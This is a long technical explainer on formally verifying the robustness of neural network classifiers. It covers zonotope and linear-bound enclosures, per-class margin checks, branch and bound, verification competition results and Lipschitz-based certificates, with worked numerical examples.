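Tighter interval arithmetic wouldn't help, since this box already fits the outputs as closely as a box can. If t ranged from −r to r, the box would pass only for r up to 0.5, while the zonotope would pass for r up to 2, the true limit. Splitting the original range of t into three pieces of length 1 does help, because all three resulting boxes pass, although in each one the highest class-2 logit equals the lowest class-1 logit.

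MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example in the MATLAB documentation, shows the same thing with a real network. Two aircraft are 15,000 feet apart and on course to collide, and the network advises a weak right turn. The verifier, which uses the linear-bound method CROWN from the previous section, certifies this advice when both speeds are uncertain by about 3%, but not when the uncertainty is about 8%.

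The second attempt failed because the verifier ruled out only two of the four rival classes, the left turns. It couldn't rule out a strong right turn or "clear of conflict", the advice to do nothing, because their output intervals overlapped with the interval for a weak right turn. MathWorks then proves the case in two ways. The first splits the range of the other aircraft's speed in half and certifies each half. The second uses α-CROWN, a slower version of the method that adjusts its linear bounds to tighten them, so that the intervals no longer overlap.

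So the network is robust at 8%, and the first enclosure was too loose to show this. The network is not robust at 25%. On its eighth attempt, a search found speeds within the allowed range at which the network advises "clear of conflict".

### The cost of the check

Checking a box bound takes almost no time. The verifier compares the lower limit of the correct class with the highest upper limit among the other classes.

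Koller and colleagues report that checking a zonotope takes on the order of p·K·q operations, where p is the number of inequalities, K the number of outputs and q the number of segments. They report that computing the enclosure takes on the order of κq³ operations, where κ is the number of layers. The check against S takes fewer operations than their general formula gives because each inequality involves only two logits.

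The earlier network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 classes, and its zonotope can have 984 segments. Comparing the correct class with its nine rivals then takes 9 × 984 = 8,856 subtractions, each followed by an absolute value and an addition. Passing the zonotope through the last two weight matrices takes about 9.8 million multiplications, roughly a thousand times the number of subtractions in the check.

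More classes would not add much computation. Each extra class adds a logit. Calculating that logit's component of one segment takes 100 multiplications, one for each unit in the last hidden layer, and checking it takes one subtraction. Extra classes add much computation only if the verifier repeats the propagation or has to solve a linear program for each rival class.

### Why the description of the target matters

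It is easy to check whether an output bound lies inside the correct-class region, because a short list of inequalities describes that region. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* that checking containment takes polynomial time whenever inequalities describe the outer polytope. The algorithm only has to maximise the left side of each inequality over the inner set.

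Other descriptions can make the problem much harder. If the outer polytope is given by its corners and the inner one by inequalities, deciding containment is coNP-complete, a result that *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) credits to Freund and Orlin. As with network verification, one counterexample, here a point of the inner polytope that lies outside the outer one, proves that the answer is "no", but no known polynomial-time algorithm settles every case. Testing each corner of the inner polytope would work, but there can be far too many of them, since a cube in 100 dimensions has only 200 inequalities but 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

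Testing whether one zonotope lies inside another is also coNP-complete. One exact method uses a linear program to check whether each corner of the inner zonotope lies in the outer one. Froese and colleagues report that a zonotope built from n segments in d dimensions has on the order of n^(d−1) corners, which is about 10²⁷ for 984 segments and 10 logits.

They explain the hardness through a link with neural networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no biases, whose output adds some ReLU units and subtracts others. Each unit max(0, w·x) is the support function, in direction x, of the line segment from the origin to w. Adding line segments together makes a zonotope, and its support function is the sum of theirs. If Z⁺ is the zonotope built from the added units and Z⁻ the one built from the subtracted units, the network's output is

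h_{Z⁺}(x) − h_{Z⁻}(x)

This is positive for some x exactly when Z⁺ extends further than Z⁻ in some direction, which means Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻.

For example, in the network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂), the positive terms correspond to a unit square and the negative term to its diagonal. The square does not fit inside the diagonal, so the network's output is positive for some input, such as x = (1, −1), where it equals 1. A fast test for zonotope containment would therefore also be a fast test for whether a given network of this kind can produce a positive output.

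The problem remains hard even when the dimension is small. Froese and colleagues prove that non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension, which is strong evidence that no algorithm runs in time equal to a fixed power of the input size multiplied by some function of the dimension. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the input size must grow at least in proportion to the dimension, so testing all the corners is essentially the best exact method.

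In practice, engineers use a faster test by Sadraddini and Tedrake, which solves one linear program. If the test succeeds, the outer zonotope contains the inner one, but the test can fail even when containment holds. Kulmburg and colleagues proved a limit on how inaccurate the test can be, which Eisenbrand and colleagues give as a factor on the order of √n for n segments. The test always succeeds if the inner zonotope would still fit when enlarged by that factor.

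Eisenbrand and colleagues improve the factor to the order of √(d/log d), which depends only on the dimension. No polynomial-time algorithm can do better if its only access to the outer set is testing whether individual points belong to it. Their algorithm is less suitable for certification because it samples points of the inner zonotope at random. If none of them lies outside the outer set, the result shows only that the inner zonotope fits inside an enlarged copy of the outer set, and there is a small chance that even this is wrong, whereas the linear program never reports containment falsely.

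### Safe sets and unsafe sets

Many reachability tools, which compute the states or outputs a system can reach, instead let the user describe an unsafe set U and try to prove that the enclosure and U have no point in common. CORA, the MATLAB toolbox that contains the verifier from *Out of the Shadows*, works this way.

For a classifier, the unsafe set U is everything outside the safe set S. In their earlier work on set-based training, Koller and colleagues define U as the set of outputs in which at least one rival class scores strictly higher than the correct class. U is therefore a union of K − 1 half-spaces, one per rival. An enclosure avoids U exactly when it avoids every half-space, which means that the maximum of y_j − y_c over the enclosure is at most zero for every rival j. Proving that the enclosure lies in S is therefore the same check as proving that it contains no unsafe output.

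The two can differ in difficulty when an output is unsafe only if it satisfies several inequalities at once. Suppose U contains the outputs that satisfy a_i·y ≤ b_i for every i. Koller and colleagues look for a single inequality that the whole enclosure violates. For a zonotope, this means finding an i for which

a_i·m − (|a_i·g₁| + … + |a_i·g_q|) > b_i

One such inequality is enough to prove safety. If U is defined by a single inequality, the test succeeds exactly when the enclosure and U are disjoint. If U has more than one, the test can fail even when they are disjoint.

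For example, suppose class 2 must never win, and the logits are (t, −1, −t) with t between −2 and 2. Class 2 never wins, because the larger of t and −t is never negative. But it beats class 1 at t = −2 and class 3 at t = 2, so neither comparison alone rules it out over the whole range, and the test is inconclusive. A linear program would settle the question by checking whether class 2 beats both other classes at any single value of t.

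The description of U is also useful after a failed check. The input set and the output enclosure share the same variables, so the verifier can turn a condition on the outputs into a condition on the inputs. In an example from *Out of the Shadows*, the first output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂ and values of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Only inputs with β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1 can produce such a value, and they make up an eighth of the input square. The verifier discards the rest and computes a tighter enclosure for what remains. This refinement reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6% on the ACAS Xu benchmark and by 65.3% on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers.

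The zonotope formula can also guide the search for a counterexample, because the signs of the terms a·g_i identify the worst point in the enclosure. In the two-class network, y₂ − y₁ is largest at e₁ = −1, e₂ = 1 and e₃ = 1. The first two values correspond to the input (0, 0), where the real network's logits are 0 and −3. Class 1 wins there by 3, the true minimum margin, so the input is not a counterexample.

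Koller and colleagues try such points as attacks whenever verification fails. On safeNLP, these attacks found counterexamples for 647 queries within 50 iterations. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, found them for 257.

### Checking part of a language model

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a containment check on language models to test whether an interpretable replacement network computes nearly the same thing as the part of the model it replaces. The check does not certify the model's choice of the next word. Researchers train replacement networks to copy one part of a model using a few active features, which they can then label with human-readable descriptions. If the copy is inaccurate, the labels may be misleading.

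The check treats the model part and its replacement as a single network whose output is the difference between their outputs. CORA encloses these differences in a zonotope and tests whether it lies inside a box that extends from −δ to δ in every coordinate. This is easy to test because the box has two inequalities per coordinate. If the test passes with a small δ, the replacement's output is close to the original's for every input in the set. The smallest δ that passes is the largest sum, over all coordinates, of the absolute values of the centre's entry and the segments' entries.

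Most of Ladner and Althoff's results concern GPT-2, which represents each token as a vector of d = 768 numbers. They estimate that the check takes on the order of d² operations and the whole procedure on the order of d² times the number of features. GPT-2's replacement networks have 24,576 features, so computing the enclosure takes far longer than the check. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sample and layer on a laptop.

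For layer 1, they verified a δ below 1 for a sparse autoencoder, a replacement network that reconstructs the vector passed between layers. The bounds were worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so looseness in the verifier was not the only cause. Set-based training reduced the verified bound for the layer-6 autoencoder by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 for every input in the set.

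These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input set from the values that paraphrases of a sentence produce at that layer, because enclosures carried through the whole model become too loose. They propose linking the layers by proving that each layer's output set lies inside the next layer's input set, which they require to be a box so that the check takes little compute. The sets they can currently verify are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

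A robustness certificate for the model's next-word prediction would need a different target, with one inequality for each token in the vocabulary other than the predicted one. No such certificate could exist for many sentences, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction in 21% of cases.

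## How does verification one rival class at a time work, and what does it cost?

A per-class verifier rewrites the last layer of the network so that its outputs are the margins over the K − 1 rival classes, then proves that none of them can become negative. Bounding all the margins takes about K times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. But the verifier can use a different relaxation for each rival, which certifies some inputs that a single enclosure does not.

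### Writing the margin into the last layer

The last layer multiplies the vector h of hidden outputs by a weight matrix and adds a bias. If w_c and w_j are the rows for the correct class and a rival, and b_c and b_j are their biases, the margin is

y_c − y_j = (w_c − w_j)·h + (b_c − b_j)

The verifier can therefore subtract one row from the other before computing any bounds. The resulting layer has one output per rival and computes the margins exactly.

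*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) includes a small network that shows how much this can help. Its logits depend on two units in the last hidden layer, h₁, which lies between 0 and 4, and h₂, which lies between 3 and 10. The logits for classes 1 to 4 are h₁ + 2h₂, h₁ − h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁. Guo and colleagues treat class 3 as correct, but class 1 always scores at least 3 higher, so we treat class 1 as correct here. The lowest value its logit can take is 6.

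| Rival | Highest logit of the rival | Bound from separate logits | Margin | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1 | 5 | 3h₂ | 9 |
| Class 3 | 14 | −8 | h₂ | 3 |
| Class 4 | 8 | −2 | 2h₂ − h₁ | 2 |

Both bounds use only intervals for the hidden units. Bounding the logits separately rules out only class 2, while bounding the margins rules out all three rivals. For class 3, the separate bounds combine the smallest h₁ and h₂ in one logit with the largest h₁ and h₂ in the other. Subtracting the logits first cancels h₁ and leaves a single h₂.

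If a hidden unit's weights in the two rows have the same sign, subtracting first raises the bound by the smaller absolute weight times the width of the unit's range. If the signs differ, the unit contributes no improvement. For class 3, the improvement is 1 × 4 + 1 × 7 = 11, which raises the bound from −8 to 3. Subtracting first never makes the bound worse, because no unit's contribution is negative.

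A zonotope gives the same benefit without changing the last layer. Any advantage the per-class formulation has over a zonotope comes from how it handles the ReLU units.

### Carrying K − 1 rows backward

A backward pass, introduced earlier as a way to combine linear bounds across layers, can bound all the margins together:

1. Start with a matrix that has one row per rival, containing the weight differences w_c − w_j.
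2. At each ReLU layer, multiply every positive entry by the slope of that unit's lower line and every negative entry by the slope of its upper line. Add the contributions of the lines' intercepts to a constant kept for each row.
3. Multiply the matrix by the weight matrix of the layer before, and add the effect of that layer's bias to the constants.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain. Each row is now a linear function v·x′ + k that never exceeds the margin over its rival.
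5. Minimise each function over the input set. For a ball of radius ε around x in the maximum norm, the minimum is v·x + k minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in v.

In step 2, the verifier chooses which line to use based on the sign of an entry, and the same hidden unit's entry can be positive in one rival's row and negative in another's.

Each row passes through each earlier weight matrix once, just as the data does in an ordinary run. In the earlier example network, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 classes, an ordinary run takes 78,400 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 89,400 multiplications. The backward pass carries nine rows through the first two matrices, which takes 9 × 88,400 = 795,600 multiplications, plus 1,800 for the slopes. The total is 8.9 times that of an ordinary run. The factor of 10 given earlier, or K in general, also counts the row that Xu and colleagues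 keep for the correct class against itself.

Memory use grows in the same way, and memory can run out first. In training runs from 2020, Xu and colleagues found that the K-row pass made training on CIFAR-10 4.7 times slower for a seven-layer convolutional network and 9.0 times slower for a ResNeXt network. Two other architectures ran out of memory. All four ran out of memory on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, so they merged the rows into a single loss value for training. Verification needs less memory because it can handle one image at a time, while these runs processed 100 or 256 at once.

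### Choosing slopes for each rival

The slope of an unstable ReLU's lower line, anywhere from 0 to 1, affects each margin differently, as a network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows. Its hidden units are a₁ = max(0, x), which is unstable, and a₂ = max(0, x + 1), which always equals x + 1. The logits are

y₁ = 2a₁ + 0.8
y₂ = 0
y₃ = 2a₂ − 2

At x = 0 the logits are 0.8, 0 and 0, so the network predicts class 1. The margin over class 2 is 2a₁ + 0.8, and the margin over class 3 is 2a₁ − 2x + 0.8. Both have a true minimum of 0.8, so the network is robust on the whole interval.

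If the lower line is αx, the verifier replaces a₁ with αx in both margins. The bounds become 0.8 − 2α for class 2 and 0.8 − 2(1 − α) for class 3.

| Slope α | Margin over class 2 | Margin over class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| ½ | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

Certifying the input against class 2 requires a slope of at most 0.4, and certifying it against class 3 requires a slope of at least 0.6, so no single slope works for both. The standard zonotope has slope ½, so it fails against both rivals. A per-class verifier uses slope 0 for class 2 and slope 1 for class 3, which makes both bounds exact.

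Every slope gives a valid enclosure, and the per-class verifier tests each rival against the enclosure that suits it best. A single enclosure could match this by keeping both lower lines, a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ x, but it would then be a general polytope, and checking it would require a linear program for each rival. The work for K − 1 rivals would move from the bounding step to the check.

The verifier α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, changing them in small steps that raise the lower bound. Ladner and colleagues describe how its competition version adjusts the slopes behind the hidden-layer bounds at the same time. Each step repeats the bounding computation, so 20 steps require at least 20 times as much computation.

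### Sharing work between rivals

The input ranges of the hidden units don't depend on the rival class, so the verifier can compute them once and use them in all K − 1 proofs.

In the network with 200 hidden units, the backward passes for the hidden ranges and the nine rivals process 209 rows in total, whereas nine entirely separate runs would process 1,809. With thousands of hidden units, the rivals' rows are a tiny part of the total. The K-fold increase in computation is therefore most noticeable when the hidden ranges take little computation, as with intervals, or when there are very many classes.

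Tuning the hidden bounds for one rival reduces this advantage. The tuned bounds remain valid for the other rivals, but different slopes might have given tighter bounds for them.

A graphics processor (GPU) reduces the running time further. The rows form one matrix, so the GPU handles all the rivals in one multiplication per layer. The number of operations is unchanged, but many of them run at the same time, as far as memory allows.

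The verifier can also run its slower methods only on the cases that faster ones fail to certify. *Cascading Robustness Verification* describes an MNIST example in which a verifier based on semidefinite programs took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the inputs. Running a linear-programming verifier first reduced the time to 72 minutes and raised the certified share to 36%. The combination certified more because the semidefinite solver had failed to converge on some inputs. Both verifiers bound the margin over one rival at a time, so the same approach could work for the separate rivals of a single input.

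### Trying the most dangerous rival first

A verifier can refute robustness with a single altered input for which one rival wins, but to certify robustness it needs a proof for each of the K − 1 rivals. The order in which it checks the rivals therefore makes little difference for a robust input, but a good order can save a lot of time for one that isn't robust. Suppose there are nine rivals, only one can win, and each takes equally long to check. A random order reaches the winning rival on the fifth check on average, while the best order reaches it on the first.

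Guo and colleagues use this idea in a method called eager falsification. The method first runs a quick pass to compute a range for each logit, then ranks the rivals by "affinity", the rival's highest logit minus the correct class's lowest. It drops any rival with a negative affinity, because that rival's logit is always below the correct class's. It sends the others to an existing verifier, starting with the highest affinity, and stops as soon as the verifier finds a counterexample. If the verifier can't decide about a rival, the method continues with the next one but can no longer certify the input.

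In the four-class example above, class 3 has an affinity of 8 and class 4 an affinity of 2, while class 2 drops out. Neither remaining rival can win. Affinity compares separate logits, so it keeps some rivals that a bound on the margin would eliminate at once.

The affinity ranking of rivals can change with ε, while a simpler ranking by scores on the unaltered image cannot. For one image of a seven, 3 has the highest unaltered score among the wrong classes. It also ranks first by affinity at ε = 5, but drops to third at ε = 7, where 9 ranks first. At ε = 3 the affinity ranking eliminates every rival, which proves robustness without a call to the main verifier.

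Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested them on 100 MNIST images, using eight networks. The largest speed-up, defined as the time saved divided by the new running time, was 218. It was for DeepZ, the zonotope verifier, whose running time for the 100 images fell from 2,362 seconds to about 11.

The order of the rivals contributed little to that figure. All 100 images were robust, and the ranking pass eliminated almost all rivals before DeepZ began, so it took up nearly all of the 11 seconds. The verifier Neurify already dropped beaten rivals, so its results isolate the effect of ordering, with a largest speed-up of 4.55 times.

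The benefit also shrinks as ε grows. On a network with 48 hidden units, DeepZ alone took between 19 and 20 seconds at each of the following radii:

| ε | Images certified, of 99 | Time with eager falsification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 54 | 16.2 s |
| 9 | 6 | 19.7 s |

At large radii, the logit ranges overlap so much that the quick pass can rule out hardly any rivals. DeepZ can't produce counterexamples, so checking rivals in a better order doesn't let it stop early. The method never changed the number of images that DeepZ certified, because it doesn't change the underlying proofs.

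### Splitting when the first bound fails

If the bound for some rival is negative and no attack succeeds, a complete verifier uses branch and bound, which splits an unstable unit into its on and off cases. If the verifier for the one-input network above uses slope ½ for both rivals, both bounds are −0.2, so it has to split a₁.

When the unit is on, a₁ = x and the margin over class 2 is 2x + 0.8. If x could still range from −1 to 1, the lower bound would fall to −1.2, so the verifier has to use the condition that defines this case, x ≥ 0. β-CROWN, the method behind the current competition winner, builds such conditions into the backward pass. Here it subtracts βx from the margin, with β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0, the result can't exceed the true margin, and β = 2 gives exactly 0.8. When the unit is off, a₁ = 0 and the margin is 0.8 everywhere.

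The verifier can build a separate search tree for each rival, or one shared tree in which every case must rule out all rivals. Ren and colleagues use a shared tree and bound the smallest margin over all rivals at each node. In the one-input network, splitting a₁ proves both margins positive, so a shared tree ends with two cases, while separate trees end with four in total.

Separate trees are better when the rivals depend on different units. If one rival requires splits on three units and another on three different units, two separate trees have 8 + 8 = 16 final cases, while a shared tree may need all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In a shared tree, the verifier can still stop checking a rival below any node where it has ruled that rival out, since a proof for a larger case also covers its parts.

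The choice of what to split matters a great deal in either arrangement. *Out of the Shadows*, by Koller and colleagues, compared two rules on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. One rule chose splits by their estimated effect on the network's output at the centre of the input set, and the other by their effect on the size of the output enclosure. The second rule needed an average of 620 subproblems, compared with 8,581 for the first.

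Ren and colleagues save time by skipping nodes. Each split usually raises the bound, so the verifier must find where the bound turns positive along each path through the tree. Their method makes several splits at once, then narrows down where the change occurs, much like a search through a sorted list. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% across five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The bound doesn't always rise after a split, because the optimised slopes can settle on worse values. In four of the five networks, the bound never dropped on at least 97% of the paths, and in the fifth, an MNIST network, it never dropped on 72%. Most drops were brief, so the search still worked.

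GPUs also speed up this step, because the subproblems are independent and a verifier can process many at once. Koller and colleagues found that the longest verification time on ACAS Xu fell from 40.1 seconds on a CPU to 6.9 seconds on a GPU with batches of up to 1,024 subproblems.

### Discarding inputs that are already safe

When a bound fails, the verifier can still discard the inputs that the zonotope shows to be safe. Koller and colleagues call this specification-driven input refinement.

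For rival j, the difference y_j − y_c is a constant plus multiples of the input variables and of the error variables that the ReLU steps added. The verifier sets each error variable to the value that makes this difference largest. This leaves one linear inequality in the input variables that every input for which the rival wins must satisfy.

In the one-input network, the zonotope step gives a₁ = ½x + ¼ + ¼e, where the error variable e lies between −1 and 1. The margin over class 2 is x + 1.3 + ½e. Even at e = −1, this is negative only if x < −0.8, so the verifier discards all inputs with x ≥ −0.8. For the remaining inputs, a₁ is always 0 and the margin is exactly 0.8, which completes the proof.

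The margin over class 3 is −x + 1.3 + ½e, which can be negative only if x is above 0.8. In that range, a₁ is always on, and the margin is again 0.8.

This works because the verifier refines the input set separately for each rival. The two dangerous regions lie at opposite ends of the interval, so the smallest interval containing both is the original one. Koller and colleagues state their method for an unsafe set defined by inequalities that must all hold. A single rival's half-space is such a set, but the union of several generally isn't.

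Their algorithm alternates refinement with splitting and with attacks on the inputs that remain. Refinement reduced the number of subproblems on every benchmark they tried, but it didn't always save time:

| Benchmark | Average time without refinement | Average time with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| TLL Verify Bench (2 inputs) | 18.7 s | 36.1 s |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1.6 s | 0.3 s |
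| Collins RUL CNN (maintenance) | 8.6 s | 0.1 s |

With only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges already works well, and the extra computation may not be worthwhile. In the hardest ACAS Xu cases, the longest time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, an improvement that the average does not reflect.

On a benchmark of image classifiers, refinement raised the share of solved instances from 40.0% to 81.1%. All 74 additional results were counterexamples, and the number of proofs stayed at 18. Refinement therefore made the search for violations much more effective on this benchmark, but it didn't make the verifier less conservative. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 87.8% of the same benchmark and proved 24 instances robust.

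### How competition verifiers handle the rivals

VNN-COMP 2026 required participants to treat robustness as a question of whether a counterexample exists. Each specification describes an altered input for which the network predicts class 1, or class 2, or any other rival class. A verifier refutes robustness by finding an input that satisfies any one of these alternatives, and proves it by ruling them all out. It can check the alternatives one at a time or together.

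The number of rival classes matters because verification time is limited. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 100 instances, which at 3.6 minutes each use the full allowance of six hours. A tool that divided 3.6 minutes equally among the 199 rival classes of a TinyImageNet classifier would have about one second for each.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the methods described above. It uses the bounding library that Xu and colleagues introduced, whose backward pass carries one row for each output, and runs it on a GPU. It optimises the slopes and then applies branch and bound. It also adds inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks it can use mixed-integer programming, which uses a 0-or-1 variable to represent the state of each unstable unit.

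Other entrants approached the alternatives differently. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, searches over on-off patterns with techniques from logic solvers and records combinations it has ruled out. CORA, in sixth, encloses the outputs in zonotopes. ACT, in tenth, draws on eager falsification and the node-skipping method of Ren and colleagues. Agate, in thirteenth and last place, combines the network and the whole specification into a single model.

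The ranking is weak evidence about which treatment of rivals is best. It adds up scores from many benchmarks, some of which don't involve classifiers. α,β-CROWN entered all of them, but ACT entered only 14. Agate's developer describes it as an early implementation still in progress, so its rank is little evidence of how well merging the alternatives works.

### Tests with known answers

Competition organisers usually don't know in advance whether an instance is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) addresses this by constructing networks whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument.

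One of its constructions uses the per-class formulation directly. For each rival class, a mixed-integer program finds the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the rival's score equal to the correct class's score. The smallest of these sizes is the exact radius at which robustness ends. If ε is set just below this radius, the input is robust, but only by a very small margin.

The main experiment gave five verifiers 225 robust instances, with 600 seconds for each:

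| Verifier | Certified | Wrongly called non-robust | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Many of the eight wrong answers came from numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers reported counterexamples when ε was 99.9% of the exact radius. The totals also depend heavily on which kinds of network each tool supports. Fourteen instances were built from pairs of unstable units such that, at any given input, at least one unit in each pair is on. PyRAT certified all 14 of these, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six, Marabou two and nnenum none.

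A more serious error appeared in a separate test, where ε was set above the exact radius so that the inputs were not robust. One widely used verifier, which the paper doesn't name, sometimes certified them. Its mixed-integer routine checked the rival classes one after another but returned only the result for the last, so it certified an input if the last rival couldn't win, even when an earlier one could. The developers have since corrected the routine, which now reports a counterexample as soon as it finds a rival that can win and certifies the input only after ruling out every rival.

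The 225 robust instances are less informative about how efficiently verifiers handle many rivals. In 110 of them, every rival's logit is fixed at zero, so all the margins are identical. Another 22 have only two classes, so there is one rival. Choosing slopes for each rival or finding the best order can't help on these 132 instances, because each has only one distinct margin to bound.

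## What is lost when a single ball or ellipsoid bounds the outputs?

A ball is the simplest enclosure to compute, because its size depends only on how fast the network's outputs can change. But it includes equally large logit changes in every direction, so it fails to certify many robust inputs. An ellipsoid can fit the outputs more closely because it can be longer in the directions in which they vary more. Separate checks against each rival class, however, certify every input that an ellipsoid does, as long as both methods use the same relaxation of the network.

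### The ball and the factor of √2

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input a distance d moves the logit vector by at most Ld. If the input can move by up to ε in Euclidean distance, every output lies in a ball of radius r = Lε around the original logits.

Inside this ball, the margin over a rival shrinks fastest when the correct class's logit falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. If each moves by s, the logit vector moves a distance of √(s² + s²) = √2·s, so s is at most r/√2. The margin then loses 2s, which equals √2·r. The ball therefore lies inside the correct-class region exactly when

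original margin over j ≥ √2·L·ε for every rival j

Only the smallest margin matters, so one comparison covers all the rival classes. Dividing that margin by √2·L gives the largest radius the ball can certify. Brau and colleagues give the rule for other norms. For example, if L is defined using the maximum norm for both inputs and logits, the factor is 2 instead of √2, because one logit can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε.

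In the earlier three-class example, the logits are (2 + t, 1 + t, 0). Let t be the network's input, with original value 0 and ε = 1.5, so t ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. Raising t by 1 moves the logits by (1, 1, 0), a distance of √2, so L = √2. Certifying robustness with the ball therefore requires a margin of √2 × L × ε = √2 × √2 × 1.5 = 3. The original margins are 1 over class 2 and 2 over class 3, so the ball cannot certify robustness against either class, although the network is robust.

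A better estimate of L wouldn't help, because no smaller ball around (2, 1, 0) contains all the outputs. The problem is the ball's shape, which allows the logits to move along (−1, 1, 0), the direction that reduces the margin over class 2 fastest. The actual logits move only along (1, 1, 0), which leaves that margin unchanged.

### A separate constant for each pair of classes

A verifier can avoid this loss by bounding how fast each margin changes. Let L_cj be the Lipschitz constant of f_c − f_j, the margin over rival j. The decision is safe if the original margin over each rival is at least L_cj·ε. Since L_cj is never more than √2·L, this check certifies every decision that the ball certifies.

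In the three-class example, the margin over class 2 is always 1, so its constant is 0. The margin over class 3 is 2 + t, so its constant is 1. The required margin falls from 3 to 0 for class 2 and from 3 to 1.5 for class 3, and both checks pass.

Pairwise constants take little extra computation. A valid L_cj is the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers times the length of w_c − w_j, the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. The constants don't depend on the input, so they can be computed once and used for every image. The gain is largest for classes with similar rows. If the rows are perpendicular and each has length 1, their difference has length √2 and there is no gain.

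A verifier bounds the Lipschitz constant of several layers together by multiplying their individual constants. A weight matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1.

In the earlier two-class network, the first matrix has spectral norm √2 and the second has 3.26, so L is about 4.61. At the input (1, −1) the margin is 7, and the ball gives a certified radius of 7 / (√2 × 4.61) = 1.07. The two rows of the last matrix, (1, 2) and (3, 0), differ by a vector of length 2√2, so the pairwise constant is 2√2 × √2 = 4 and the certified radius is 7/4 = 1.75. This second radius is exact, because the two logits tie at (1, 0.75), which is 1.75 from the input.

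That radius also covers the earlier box, in which each coordinate moves by up to 1, because the box's corners are only √2 ≈ 1.41 from its center. The margin in the box is at least 7 − 4√2 ≈ 1.34, which is slightly better than the zonotope's bound of 1.

Pairwise constants don't always recover the whole loss. The one-input network used earlier to compare ReLU slopes is robust at x = 0 for every radius, since neither margin falls below 0.8. Its margin over class 2 is 2·max(0, x) + 0.8, which has slope 2 for positive x but never decreases as x rises. The Lipschitz constant doesn't reflect the direction of change, so the check assumes the margin could fall by 2 per unit of distance.

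| Network | Radius certified by the ball | Radius certified by pairwise constants | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, logits (2 + t, 1 + t, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Two inputs, two classes | 1.07 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| One input, three classes | 0.2 | 0.4 | Unlimited |

### Networks trained to pass the check

Multiplying the layers' constants can greatly overstate L in a deep network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although together they leave positive inputs unchanged. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million.

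Training can keep the constants small and the margins large. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, describe globally robust networks, or GloRo Nets, which build the pairwise check into the network. If class c has the highest score, the network adds an extra "reject" logit equal to

the maximum over rivals j of f_j(x) + ε·L_cj

If the reject logit is the highest, another class might overtake c within distance ε, so the network does not certify its answer. In the two-class network, the logits at (1, −1) are 4 and −3. For ε = 1 the reject logit is −3 + 4 = 1, so the network certifies class 1. For ε = 2 it is −3 + 8 = 5, so the network rejects the input. During training, the reject option counts as another wrong class, so the usual loss function favors margins that are large compared with the constants.

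Certification then takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network. Leino and Fredrikson used GloRo to certify a safety property of the aircraft-avoidance task ACAS Xu in a single run. Earlier formal methods needed hours, even on smaller networks. The comparison favours GloRo because its network was trained to be easy to certify.

The power method estimates each spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping too early could produce a false certificate.

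The main weakness is accuracy. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60% for input changes measured by Euclidean distance, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-based networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and improved on earlier ones by up to 8% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. Its largest networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

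Lipschitz control also works well in the maximum norm, as the SortNet result reported earlier shows, though results in the two norms aren't directly comparable.

LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the constants doesn't overstate how much the matrices stretch their inputs. An ordinary training step adds a correction to the matrix, which would make it no longer orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the matrix by a slight rotation, which they approximate with a few terms of a series. After each pass through the training data, they reset the matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

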